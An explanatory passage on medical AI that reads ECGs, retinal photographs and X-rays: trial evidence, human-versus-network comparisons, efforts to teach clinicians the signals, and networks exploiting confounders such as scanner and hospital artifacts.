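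A larger American test had much better results. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson, Strom and colleagues, 2026) covered 13,960 patients at four sites who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other. Of these, 7.9% had a low EF. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%. Per 1,000 patients, that means about 67 correct alarms, 151 false alarms and 12 missed cases. The algorithm gave a negative result for 78% of patients, and 98.4% of those did not have a low EF.

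Carter's team therefore suggested using a negative result to put off an echocardiogram when nothing else points to heart disease. That is plausible for patients like these, although their doctors had all wanted a scan. Carter also co-wrote the original Mayo study, so this test on new patients was not fully independent.

The regulatory status of the ECG tools is clearer than that of the retinal tools. The FDA gave the Mayo algorithm breakthrough designation, and the clinic licensed it to the company Anumana, according to Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*. The FDA has since cleared the device that Carter's team tested, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*.

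The evidence mostly suggests that performance is stable. Shaulian and colleagues cite a study in which a network for detecting low EF performed steadily over time and across demographic groups. *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* describes another study, of almost 100,000 patients, in which the AUC for an EF of 35% or less stayed high in all five racial and ethnic groups. It also describes a different network, for predicting heart failure, that was markedly less accurate in young Black women. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), four of whom work for the company Carelog, reported in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction* that performance held up even with demographically unbalanced training data. The clearest weakness is with certain electrical patterns, as an existing network did worse in patients in a European cohort who had a fast heart rate,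 atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex.

In July 2026, a team at Wake Forest University published networks that sort ECGs into four groups. They trained and tested them on nearly 1.08 million ECGs from 165,243 patients. One group had an EF below 40%, another an EF from 40% to just under 50%, and a third had heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF), in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but does not fill or function normally. The last group had none of these. HealthDay (2026) gives these AUCs:

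| Condition | 12 leads | One lead |
|---|---|---|
| EF below 40% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| EF 40% to under 50% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| HFpEF | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The drop in the second row is unsurprising, because EF measurements vary by several points, which makes a narrow band of EF a noisy label. HFpEF is difficult for a different reason, which is that doctors usually diagnose it by combining symptoms, ultrasound measurements, blood tests and risk factors, so its label depends more on judgment than an EF label does. In children, the 12-lead network reached 0.97 for an EF below 40% but only 0.64 for HFpEF, with 142 cases in all.

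The Wake Forest team also compared the ECG with ordinary clinical data. Models that used only clinical data did not carry over well to other patients, and adding those data to the ECG network did not significantly improve it. The retinal network for heart attacks, by contrast, predicted no better than a few facts about the patient did. If the ECG network were mainly estimating age and sex, the models that used only clinical data should have done about as well.

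One lead is nearly enough for the network, which matters because many smartwatches record one. But the team has not tested the network on data from wearables, according to Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *AI tool detects hard-to-identify heart dysfunction from standard ECGs* (2026). The team is now piloting the tool in a family medicine clinic.

### The EAGLE trial

An AUC from old records shows how well a network ranks patients who have already had a scan. It doesn't show whether doctors will act on an alert they cannot check by looking at the trace, or how many of the flagged patients would have been diagnosed anyway. A randomised trial can show both, because it includes a group of similar patients whose doctors receive no alerts.

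Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic ran such a trial, EAGLE, at 45 clinics and hospitals in Minnesota and Wisconsin, and published it as *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). They randomised 120 primary care teams either to receive the network's results or to practise as usual. The teams had 348 clinicians according to the Mayo Clinic, but the paper's abstract lists 181 in one arm and 177 in the other, a total of 358. Over eight months, 22,641 adults without known heart failure had an ECG under these teams' care.

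Clinicians in the intervention arm got an email suggesting an echocardiogram when the network flagged a patient. If they neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not doing so, they got more emails, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. The network also ran on control patients' ECGs, but their clinicians did not receive the results. The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an EF of 50% or less within 90 days.

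| | Usual care | Network's results |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Echocardiogram, flagged patients | 38.1% | 49.6% |

Of every 1,000 patients, 16 got a diagnosis under usual care and 21 with the network, which is one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients screened. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.01 to 1.61, is consistent with anything from almost no extra diagnoses to nine or ten per 1,000.

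The alerts may have contributed fewer than 5 extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The network flagged 6% of patients, or 60 in 1,000, and their rate of diagnosis was 5 percentage points higher in the intervention arm, which is 3 extra diagnoses. The other 2 were in patients the network had not flagged, whose doctors received no email. Rounding in the published percentages could explain part of these 2, and chance or differences between the clinics could explain the rest.

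An EF of 50% is also only just outside the normal range. Thao and colleagues reanalysed the trial, counting patients with an EF of 40% or less, for whom drugs have proven benefits. These patients made up 0.9% of the intervention arm and 0.6% of the usual-care arm, a difference of about 3 per 1,000.

Among flagged patients in the trial, 343 had an echocardiogram in the intervention arm and 253 in the control arm, and in both arms about 22% of the scans showed an EF of 40% or less. The extra scans found a low EF about as often as those doctors ordered on their own suspicion, so the alerts did not merely lead doctors to scan healthier people. Half of the flagged patients in the intervention arm still had no scan, so the trial measured the combined effect of the network and doctors' willingness to follow it.

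EAGLE did not test whether the extra diagnoses helped patients. Thao and colleagues estimated the benefit with a model that assumed early treatment works as well for these patients as it did in drug trials. The model projected an average gain of 0.014 years of healthy life per patient screened, about five days, at an extra cost of $386, which would be good value by American standards.

### Trials that counted deaths

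The closest repeat of EAGLE, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), randomised 13,631 inpatients under the care of non-cardiologists at a Taiwanese hospital. Within 30 days, 1.5% of the alert group were newly diagnosed with an EF of 50% or less, against 1.1% of the control group, so the alerts again led to about 4 extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

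In this trial the alerts did not increase the number of scans. But among flagged patients, 34.2% of the scans in the alert group showed a low EF, compared with 20.2% in the control group. Tsai's team attributes the difference to cardiologists, whom doctors consulted more often about flagged patients in the alert group, but they looked for this explanation only after seeing the data. Alternatively, knowing about the alert may have influenced the people who measured EF, since they trace the outline of the ventricle by hand. But that would mostly move measurements from just above 50% to just below it, and the extra cases were mainly between 31% and 40%.

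Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.5% in the group without. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups, was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17), meaning no difference. Thirty days is a short time to look for an effect on deaths, because drugs for a weak heart mostly prevent deaths over months and years.

One trial of a different network did find fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network trained to predict death from the ECG, using later deaths as labels. The trial randomised 15,965 patients in Taiwan, and doctors of patients in the alert group received a warning when the ECG risk score was above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group had died, against 4.3% of the control group,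 or 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83, and its confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99 only just excludes no effect.

As expected, the benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69. These patients also received more intensive care in the alert group. Their rate of cardiac death was 0.2% in the alert group and 2.4% in the control group, but this difference is based on few deaths. If about a tenth of the patients had high-risk ECGs, there were roughly 2 cardiac deaths among them in the alert group and 19 in the control group. The whole alert group had about 56 fewer deaths than the control group, so most of that difference must come from other deaths.

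The network's score rises with age, heart rate and a standard bedside score of vital signs, so doctors could already see part of what it measures. Lin said in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the alerts helped most when signs of illness were less obvious, because doctors would give intensive care to clearly critical patients anyway. The trial team could not fully explain how the alerts reduced deaths. Thirteen of the trial's authors may profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

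Such evidence is still unusual for medical AI. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol reviewed 88 earlier randomised trials and found none whose main goal was to reduce deaths. No trial has yet shown that patients live longer because a network detected low EF from their ECG.

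## What clinicians score on the same tasks, before and after training

News reports and papers about these networks often add that clinicians cannot see what the network detects. That could mean that nobody has asked clinicians to try, that they tried and failed, or that they still failed after practice with feedback on their answers. Each needs different evidence. Ophthalmologists never had to guess a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, because the record already gave it, so if they score at chance on their first attempt, they may simply not have been taught to see the signal. To show that people cannot read it, researchers would have to give them plenty of practice with feedback and find that they still fail.

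### EchoNext and 13 cardiologists

Structural heart disease covers faults in the heart's muscle and valves, such as a weak or thickened ventricle or a narrowed valve. Doctors have had little reason to look for it in an ECG. Pierre Elias, a cardiologist at NewYork-Presbyterian, said in an article on the hospital system's website that medical schools teach that "you can't detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram".

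In 2025, Timothy Poterucha, Elias and colleagues published EchoNext, a network for this task, in *Nature*. They matched 1,245,273 ECGs to echocardiograms from 230,318 patients and trained the network on about 800,000 of these pairs, according to AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025). The network receives the ECG trace, the patient's age and sex, and five standard measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration. A patient counted as diseased if the echocardiogram showed any of a list of abnormalities, including an EF of 45% or less and a ventricle wall at least 1.3 cm thick.

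Thirteen cardiologists then made 3,200 ECG readings, half with the ECG alone and half with the network's output as well.

| Who read the ECGs | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists alone | 64% | – | – |
| Cardiologists with the network's output | 69.2% | 64.7% | 72.4% |
| EchoNext alone | 77.3% | 72.6% | 80.7% |

(NewYork-Presbyterian describes the 77% as the share of structural heart problems that EchoNext identified, but that share is the sensitivity, 72.6%.)

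The figures in the last two rows are consistent only if about 42% of the readings were of patients with the disease. At that rate, calling 42% of the ECGs abnormal at random would be right 51% of the time, and calling every patient healthy would be right 58% of the time. The cardiologists' 64% therefore shows some skill at a task they had learned was impossible, but not enough to be of much use.

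The second row matters more for supervision. If the cardiologists had copied the network's answers, they would have scored about 77%. They scored 69%, so when they disagreed with the network, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. The network's output helped them, but they could not tell from the trace when to trust it.

The cardiologists were at a disadvantage because, as ICNS points out, they had neither the patient's medical history nor a physical examination. In a clinic, a doctor would know whether the patient was short of breath and could often hear a narrowed valve through a stethoscope. The network had also learned the study's exact cut-offs from hundreds of thousands of examples, while cardiologists do not normally judge from an ECG whether a wall is 1.3 cm thick.

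The team also ran EchoNext for eight months on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling their doctors. It flagged 9% of them, or more than 7,500 people. Over the following year, 55% of the flagged patients had a first echocardiogram, and nearly three-quarters of those scans showed structural heart disease, about twice the usual rate for first scans. So doctors, who could assess the whole patient, had found a reason to scan many of the same people. The team estimated that scanning the rest would have produced about 2,000 more diagnoses. That assumes the unscanned patients were as likely to be ill as the scanned ones, which is optimistic because doctors tend to scan the patients who seem sickest.

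The FDA (2026) cleared EchoNext on 8 June 2026 as software that notifies doctors of patients who may need further tests. Under the clearance, doctors may not rely on the software to diagnose or rule out disease, and patients with pacemakers are excluded. The supporting validation covered 102,219 patients in four American and Canadian health systems, 34.8% of whom had structural heart disease. Sensitivity was 73.7% and specificity 75.2%. The network did best at detecting an ejection fraction below 45%, with sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, but it found only 48% of severely thickened ventricles.

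The developers publicly released a smaller version, which performed fairly well elsewhere. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested it on 45,878 patients of a Boston hospital. Its AUC was 0.79 there, compared with 0.82 on its own test set.

In a comparison by Elias's team, cardiologists without special training detected the conditions EchoNext looks for much less well than the network did. This supports a weaker claim than the one Elias makes in Shryock (2026), *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG*, where he says that EchoNext detects conditions "that the human eye can't".

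### What the ECG machine already measures

The evidence on low EF alone is similar. According to *Physicians and Machine-Learning Algorithm Performance in Predicting Left-Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, physicians can predict a weak left ventricle from a standard ECG, with moderate agreement between them, though an algorithm did better. The physicians' sensitivity improved when only an EF of 35% or less counted as weak, so they were better at spotting the worst cases.

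*Advanced Electrocardiography Identifies Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction in Non-Ischemic Cardiomyopathy* reports a much smaller comparison, in which two cardiologists and two general practitioners read 22 ECGs. The cardiologists called the ECG abnormal for 90% of the patients with weak hearts, and the general practitioners for 85%. But they also called many other ECGs abnormal, with specificities of 63% and 58% respectively. The cardiologists' sensitivity fell to 25% when they had to name the right diagnosis rather than just call the ECG abnormal.

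An ECG machine automatically measures many features of the trace, such as the height of each wave and the length of each interval. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (Hughes, Somani and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of a network's performance these measurements could reproduce. The researchers trained several models on Stanford patients to detect an EF below 35% and tested them on 11,518 others.

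| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Height of the T wave in lead aVR | 0.77 |
| Linear formula with five measurements | 0.86 |
| Decision trees using 555 measurements | 0.92 |
| Neural network using the whole trace | 0.94 |

The difference between the last two was small enough to be due to chance. The simple formula did slightly better than a standard blood test for heart failure, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.77 in the patients who had both.

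A doctor could use the formula with a calculator. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = −9.10 + 0.00369 × T-wave height in aVR + 0.0203 × QRS duration in lead V3 + 0.0197 × heart rate − 0.000476 × lowest point of the QRS in V3 + 0.00673 × QTc

Heights are in microvolts and durations in milliseconds. The QTc is the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, corrected for heart rate. The probability of a low EF is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

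An invented patient has a T wave of −200 in aVR, a QRS of 90 ms, a heart rate of 70, a lowest point of −800 in V3 and a QTc of 420. These values give a score of −3.42 and a probability of about 3%. A second invented patient has a T wave of +50, a QRS of 130 ms, a heart rate of 95, a lowest point of −2,000 and a QTc of 480, which give a score of −0.22 and a probability of 44%. None of the second patient's values would settle the question alone, but together they justify an echocardiogram.

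The most useful single measurement comes from aVR, a lead that clinicians often ignore, as Hughes and colleagues note. Its T wave normally points down, and a shallow or upright one is a warning sign. Medical schools could teach this in a few minutes.

The result also held outside Stanford. The five-measurement formula had an AUC of 0.80 at Columbia and 0.83 among the mostly healthy volunteers of UK Biobank. The neural network had an AUC of 0.88 at Columbia but only 0.72 to 0.74 in UK Biobank, probably because the ECG machines there processed the signal differently.

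Kawakami, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*, had similar success using only age, sex and ten automatic ECG measurements. At a second Japanese hospital, their models detected an EF below 40% with an AUC of 0.90, or about 0.80 in patients whose missing measurements suggested atrial fibrillation. The models could not estimate the EF itself accurately, with an R-squared of 0.22 at that hospital. No single ECG measurement had an AUC above 0.77, so the higher performance came from combining them.

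These results fit those of Zhou's team, whose model used 71 conventional findings. Cardiologists know many of these features but not how much weight to give each one, and no one can combine 555 measurements by eye.

### Teaching people to tell a man's retina from a woman's

There was no list of known features for telling a person's sex from a retinal photograph. Delavari and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tried to extract one from a neural network and then teach it to people.

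They first trained their network on photographs of healthy eyes, so that it could not use differences between men's and women's diseases. They then made a heat map, which mainly highlighted the optic disc and the vessels, as Google's had. They also used a program to alter a photograph step by step to raise the network's output for "male" or "female" as far as possible. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like vessels, and the optic disc became more prominent, with sharper edges. The disc faded in the "female" versions.

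The researchers used these pictures to write down 14 hypotheses, such as that in men the vessels branch more, the optic disc is larger, and the area around it is darker. They did not treat the pictures as explanations, because people can read almost anything into them.

The researchers measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly in the expected direction. If none of the differences were real, fewer than one of the 14 would be significant at the 5% level on average. They then tested the nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five remained significant. In men, the network of vessels had more branching points, more branches and a greater total length, the vessels covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

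The second test also showed how small the differences were. An effect size is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. For the number of branches, it fell from 1.07 in the first 100 photographs to 0.27 in the next 400. For the area that vessels covered in the whole retina, it fell from 0.59 to 0.01. The second sample was necessary because a small first sample tends to exaggerate the effects that pass the test.

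The 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs then tried to pick the male eye from each of 100 pairs, without feedback. In a lesson of about 15 minutes, they next saw a short presentation on the differences and practised on 50 pairs with feedback after each. They then repeated the 100-pair test.

| | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
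| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Laypeople | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Nobody took the test twice without the lesson in between, so repetition could explain part of the gain. But people rarely improve at a task they do at chance level unless someone tells them the answers. The high scores during practice are harder to explain. The practice pairs may have been easier, or people may do better while they are still getting feedback.

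Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage before or after the lesson. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an experiment on sexing day-old chicks, a job that took professionals years to master. The hard part was finding a simple distinguishing feature, and once researchers had found one and explained it to novices, the novices did as well as the professionals.

The retina does not seem to have one decisive feature like that. The largest effect size among the five features that passed was 0.30. If that feature follows a bell curve in each sex, a person judging by it alone would pick the right eye in about 58% of pairs. Using all five would give about 65% if they were independent, but three of them describe the same branching network, so the true figure is lower. The trained participants scored 66%, so they may have picked up other cues during practice, or the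 test photographs may have shown larger differences than the 400 did.

A second group had less success teaching people the task. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, posted an online quiz with a tutorial on what to look for, chiefly the angle between the vessels that leave the optic disc on the nose side. Participants practised on 50 photographs with feedback and were then tested on 50 more. The 210 participants, about 30 of them ophthalmologists, averaged 54%, and the ophthalmologists did no better than the others. The researchers' network was right 82.9% of the time.

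The best participants scored around 70%, but with only 50 test photographs, the best of 210 equally skilled people would score roughly that by luck alone. The top scores therefore aren't good evidence that a few people have a talent for the task. The photographs that people found easy weren't the ones on which the network was most confident, so people and the network may have relied on different features.

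### How a pair test compares with an AUC

Scores from these studies are easy to misread because the tests differ. The Canadian participants judged pairs of eyes, one male and one female. If they chose whichever eye looked more male, their share of correct answers is their AUC, which is the chance of ranking a random male eye above a random female one. Ties don't change this, because a guess between two equal impressions is right half the time and the AUC counts a tie as half.

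An accuracy of 66% on pairs is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66. People may have had a slight advantage, because they could compare the colours of two photographs directly, while a network scores each one separately.

Judging single photographs is harder, because the participant also has to decide how strong an impression must be to count. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.66 corresponds to only about 62% accuracy on single photographs with equal numbers of men and women, and an AUC of 0.97 to about 91%. The 54% accuracy in the online quiz corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. The change of test therefore can't fully explain the gap between the two groups of trained people.

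The network that inspired the lesson also scored 0.66 on photographs from a public collection, though it reached 0.73 on those from a Vancouver hospital. Delavari and colleagues write that this is consistent with people having learned everything they could from the network, but two similar scores are weak evidence for that. The Vancouver patients in the network's data had an average age of 82, according to an earlier version of the study, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*. The patients whose photographs the team used to check the features had an average age of 43. People and the network may therefore have been tested on quite different eyes.

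Networks trained on more photographs do far better. Delavari and colleagues list four that predict sex, including their own:

| Network | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Berk and colleagues | 1,746 | 0.72 |
| Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Google | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |

Each row uses different test photographs, so small differences between rows mean little. But different photographs can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.66 and 0.97, which remains after the lesson.

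Part of this gap comes from features that people can measure but cannot judge by eye. Yamashita and colleagues measured the colour around the optic disc, the shape of the disc, and the paths and angles of the vessels in 112 young volunteers. A statistical model predicted sex from these measurements with 77.9% accuracy, but 76 of the volunteers were men, so calling everyone a man would have been right 68% of the time. Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita's team tested about 40 measurements on the same people without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, a later study of a Japanese island population, cites an accuracy of 80.4% for this approach and concludes that the known measurements are insufficient.

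Another team used a BagNet, a network that is easier to inspect because it scores many small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores, so researchers can see how much each patch contributed. In retinal photographs, the optic disc mostly provided evidence for "male" and the macula for "female". The team still could not say what differed between the sexes in either region.

### Radiologists who sense cancer but cannot locate it

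Radiologists can often tell whether a mammogram is abnormal from a glimpse of half a second or less, even when they cannot locate the abnormality. Researchers call this impression the gist of the image. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues with subtle abnormalities that radiologists often miss. Radiologists separated abnormal from normal mammograms with performance equivalent to an AUC of about 0.69 after a quarter of a second and about 0.76 after two seconds. When they saw the images for half a second and then marked the abnormality on a blank outline of the breast, their marks were no better than chance. Novices could not detect the abnormalities at all.

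In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists mammograms previously reported as normal, from women whose cancer appeared at a later screening. The radiologists could sense the abnormality even in images without visible signs of cancer.

*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that radiologists did about equally well with half a second and with unlimited time, while untrained people stayed at chance either way. According to *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, the signal they detect probably comes from the texture of the whole breast, since it is also present in the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other. The study's main result is that a computer can predict radiologists' first impressions from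 such texture features. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* adds that the gist of an image holds information that detailed inspection by a person or a machine misses.

Only experts could do the task in these studies, whereas experts had no advantage over laypeople in the retinal studies. A likely reason is feedback. Radiologists learn from biopsies and later screenings which of their patients had cancer, and after thousands of cases they can respond to a pattern they cannot describe. Ophthalmologists have seen just as many retinas, but they never had to judge a patient's sex from one and then learn whether they were right.

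### How much of the gap teaching closes

Before the lesson, people picked the male retina in about 52% of pairs, and the best network would pick it in about 97%. Fifteen minutes of teaching raised people's score by about 14 percentage points, so a lack of teaching accounted for at least about a third of the 45-point gap. This figure is rough because people and the network saw different photographs. The less successful online quiz suggests that it also depends on what the lesson contains.

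The remaining two-thirds does not prove that people cannot read the signal. The lesson had only 50 practice pairs, and a network trained on 3,306 photographs did little better than the people. At ten seconds per photograph, a person would need about 4,900 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work, to look at as many as Google's network did. The radiologists' experience suggests that people can learn a diffuse signal with that much practice, but nobody in the retinal studies trained for anywhere near that long.

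Part of the gap would probably remain even then. The known differences between male and female retinas are each so slight that telling the sexes apart depends on adding up many of them with the right weights, which a person can do only roughly but a network does exactly. The ECG results show this more clearly because researchers can name the features. One neglected T wave gives an AUC of 0.77, five measurements give 0.86, and 555 give 0.92. A cardiologist could learn to look at the T wave and use a calculator for the five measurements, but would need a computer for all 555.

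## When the signal comes from the data collection and not the body

A network that adds up hundreds of faint signs in an image can also use signs that have nothing to do with the patient. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) demonstrated this by training a small standard network, ResNet18, to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer, traits that nobody expects an X-ray to show. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

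The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a government-funded American study of knees with several clinical centres. There were more than 25,000 of them, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Earlier that year, Koback, Hill and colleagues had trained the same kind of network to predict which centre an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 95% of the time (*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, 2024). The centres' patients also differed in demographics and outcomes, so a network that recognises the centre can use it to guess other things about the patient.

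According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill's team traced the beans and beer predictions to several variables of this kind, including differences in X-ray equipment and markers that identify the site. The team's attempts to remove such clues were only marginally successful. Hill said the network could even learn the year of an X-ray, and that when the team blocked one clue, the network learned another it had previously ignored.

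Beer is a less clear example than beans. Men drink more beer than women on average, and a knee X-ray may well show a patient's sex, so part of the 0.73 could come from sex differences in the body, though not from any effect of beer on the knee.

### How a clinic becomes a clue

If a label is more common at one clinic than elsewhere, a model can predict it from a trace the clinic leaves in its images. The trace might be the brightness of the image, the width of its border or a letter the technician placed beside the knee.

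Suppose a northern and a southern clinic each X-ray 1,000 knees. In the north 700 of the patients avoid beer, and in the south 300 do. The northern machine produces slightly brighter images, and the network uses only this difference, so it gives every northern knee a higher score for avoiding beer. If we randomly pair someone who avoids beer with someone who drinks it, the avoider is northern and the drinker southern in 49% of pairs, and the network ranks them correctly. In 9% of pairs the reverse is true, and it ranks them wrongly. In the other 42%, both come from the same clinic, and the network is right half the time by chance. The AUC is 0.49 + 0.21, or 0.70. When the clinics are the same size and their shares add up to 100%, the AUC equals the larger share, so a split of 63% and 37% would be enough to reproduce the result for beans.

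Testing on new patients from the same two clinics would not expose the problem, because brightness would still correlate with the label. Within either clinic alone, the AUC is 0.5. At a third clinic with a different machine, the scores could be high or low regardless of the label.

The label in this example is hard, and the predictions match it much more often than chance. A hard label can therefore show that a prediction is right, but not what it is based on.

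The direction from which a chest X-ray is taken can be a clue of this kind. Technicians usually take the image from back to front (the PA view) with the patient standing, but often use the front-to-back (AP) view for patients too ill to stand. In 112,104 chest X-rays from one American collection, AP images were more likely to have labels such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, even after adjustment for other variables. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* attributes this partly to the imaging and partly to which patients get which view. A network can learn to recognise the view and predict illness from it without detecting any fluid.

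The clue can also be another trait of the patient. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on echocardiogram videos from two Californian hospitals to predict age, sex and race. They then built training sets in which race was correlated with sex to varying degrees, from sets where half of the white patients and half of the others were men to sets where all the white patients were men and all the others women. Across these sets, and similar ones that tied race to age, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the top of that range, the network predicted race about as well as it could predict sex or age, as we would expect if it was using them to infer race. When the team varied the mix of races instead, the AUCs for sex and age stayed between 0.80 and 0.84.

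### Hip fractures and hospital routine

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues measured how much of a diagnosis could come from such clues. They used 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained models based on Inception-v3, the design behind Google's retinal network, to predict from these X-rays the fracture, five facts about the patient (age, sex, BMI, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about how the hospital handled the case.

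The models predicted all 20 variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the type of scanner, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture. Hospital facts known at the time of the X-ray, such as the scanner and the department, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 on their own, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

To find out what the image model relied on, the team tested it on all 207 test X-rays with a fracture and a similar number without one. They chose the X-rays without a fracture in four ways, each matching the fracture X-rays more closely than the last.

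| How the team chose X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched for all five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Matched for patient and hospital facts | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). If the team had stopped after matching for age and sex, the model would have looked sound.

The method probably explains much of why the model learned nothing directly about fractures, even though many are plainly visible on X-rays. The team took a network pretrained on everyday photographs, shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised each one in ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images. Those differences came mainly from the scanner, so the summary could easily have lost a thin fracture line.

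An Australian network from Gale and colleagues passed the same kind of test. Its AUC was 0.99 with both randomly chosen and matched comparison patients, although the records offered fewer variables to match on. Gale's team had first trained a network to crop the image to the hip joint, used much higher resolution and had more fractures to train on. A network can therefore avoid shortcuts, but a good AUC without matching doesn't show whether it has.

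Software extracted the New York fracture labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels recorded the radiologists' judgments. The radiologists also had other images and information about the patient, so some of the fractures they reported may not have been visible in the X-ray that the model received.

Shortcuts matter even if the hospital's routines never change. A doctor who receives the model's score will also consider the patient's age and any recent fall. If the score already reflects them, the doctor counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley's team simulated this by combining the score with the patient facts as if they were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the patient facts together. The loss was small, but a doctor could not detect it in an individual case.

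### Race in chest X-rays

The most disputed case is predicting the race patients report. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three large American collections of chest X-rays to predict whether a patient was Asian, Black or white. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 within each collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when they tested each network on the other two. Similar networks reached 0.81 for mammograms and 0.96 for chest CT scans.

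The label is hard, but it is a social category. Gichoya and colleagues point out that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. So it isn't obvious what in the body the network could be detecting, and the team tried a series of explanations:

- Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels alone with no more than 0.61.
- Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65.
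- The network still reached 0.94 among patients whose X-rays had no abnormal finding.
- Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.
- Networks trained on images from a single machine type or hospital location still performed well.

When the team trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, the AUC was only 0.75. Disease may have mattered more than it appeared to in the other tests, or balancing the groups may have left too few images for training.

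The team also could not find where in the image the information was. The network usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. It still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

Information found throughout an image could come from its overall brightness and contrast. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, using only counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that these counts were enough to identify race. But shades of grey depend on the patient's tissues as well as on the machine's settings and the image-processing software.

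In the later paper *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that the way X-rays were taken and processed influenced networks that predict race, partly because of biases in the hospitals' data. Sutariya and Petersen identify the view, AP or PA, as a major contributor. These findings are consistent with Gichoya's result for single machines, since a hospital can use different views and settings for different patients on the same machine.

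*RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction of race. Its evidence comes from a program that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. These descriptions can identify plausible clues, but the network may not use them. It is still unclear how much of the 0.98 score comes from the body.

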